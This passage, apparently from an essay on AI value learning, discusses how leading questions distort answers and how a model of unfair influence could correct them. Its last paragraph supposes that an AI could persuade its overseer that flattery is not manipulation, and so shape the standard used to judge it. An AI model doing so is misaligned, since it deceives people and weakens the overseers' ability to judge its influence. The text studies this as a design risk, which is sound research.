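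To measure that figure, researchers would have to find people who value cake and count how many say "death" when asked a leading question. But they can find out who values cake only by asking, or by watching what people do and interpreting it. In the original example, 10% of people say "death" to the plain question and 80% say it to the leading one, which fits two explanations. If the plain answers are true, the leading question misleads 70 of the 90 people in every hundred who value cake. If the leading question brings out what people really want, 80 in every hundred value death, and the plain question makes 70 of them hide it.

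Almost everyone would choose the first account, because we already believe that leading questions distort what people say. But that belief is a normative assumption, which the AI can't derive from the data. The designers could write it in, or the AI could collect people's views on which influences are unfair. Kanwal and Tran, who would limit how far an AI may change someone, give a similar role to meta-preferences. These would restrict the AI's actions but wouldn't define its reward. In each case, the AI would use a model based on some answers to correct others.

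This circularity may be manageable, because judgements about influence could be more stable than the answers they correct. A person who can't say whether she values the run may still be sure she would object to being lied to about her knees. People also widely agree that threats and deception make an answer less trustworthy. A model built on such clear cases could remove the worst incentives, even if it couldn't settle subtler cases, such as the effect of the order of two survey questions.

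Its weakness is that an AI that keeps learning the model while it acts may gain by shaping the model too. If Nora's opinion decides whether flattery counts as manipulation, an AI that wants to use flattery has a reason to persuade her that it doesn't. The designers could prevent this by collecting people's judgements before they turn the AI on and then fixing the model, as with the envelope that someone filled an hour ago. But they would have to foresee the kinds of influence a more capable AI might discover. If they missed one, the AI would treat the answers it got that way as genuine evidence of what people want.
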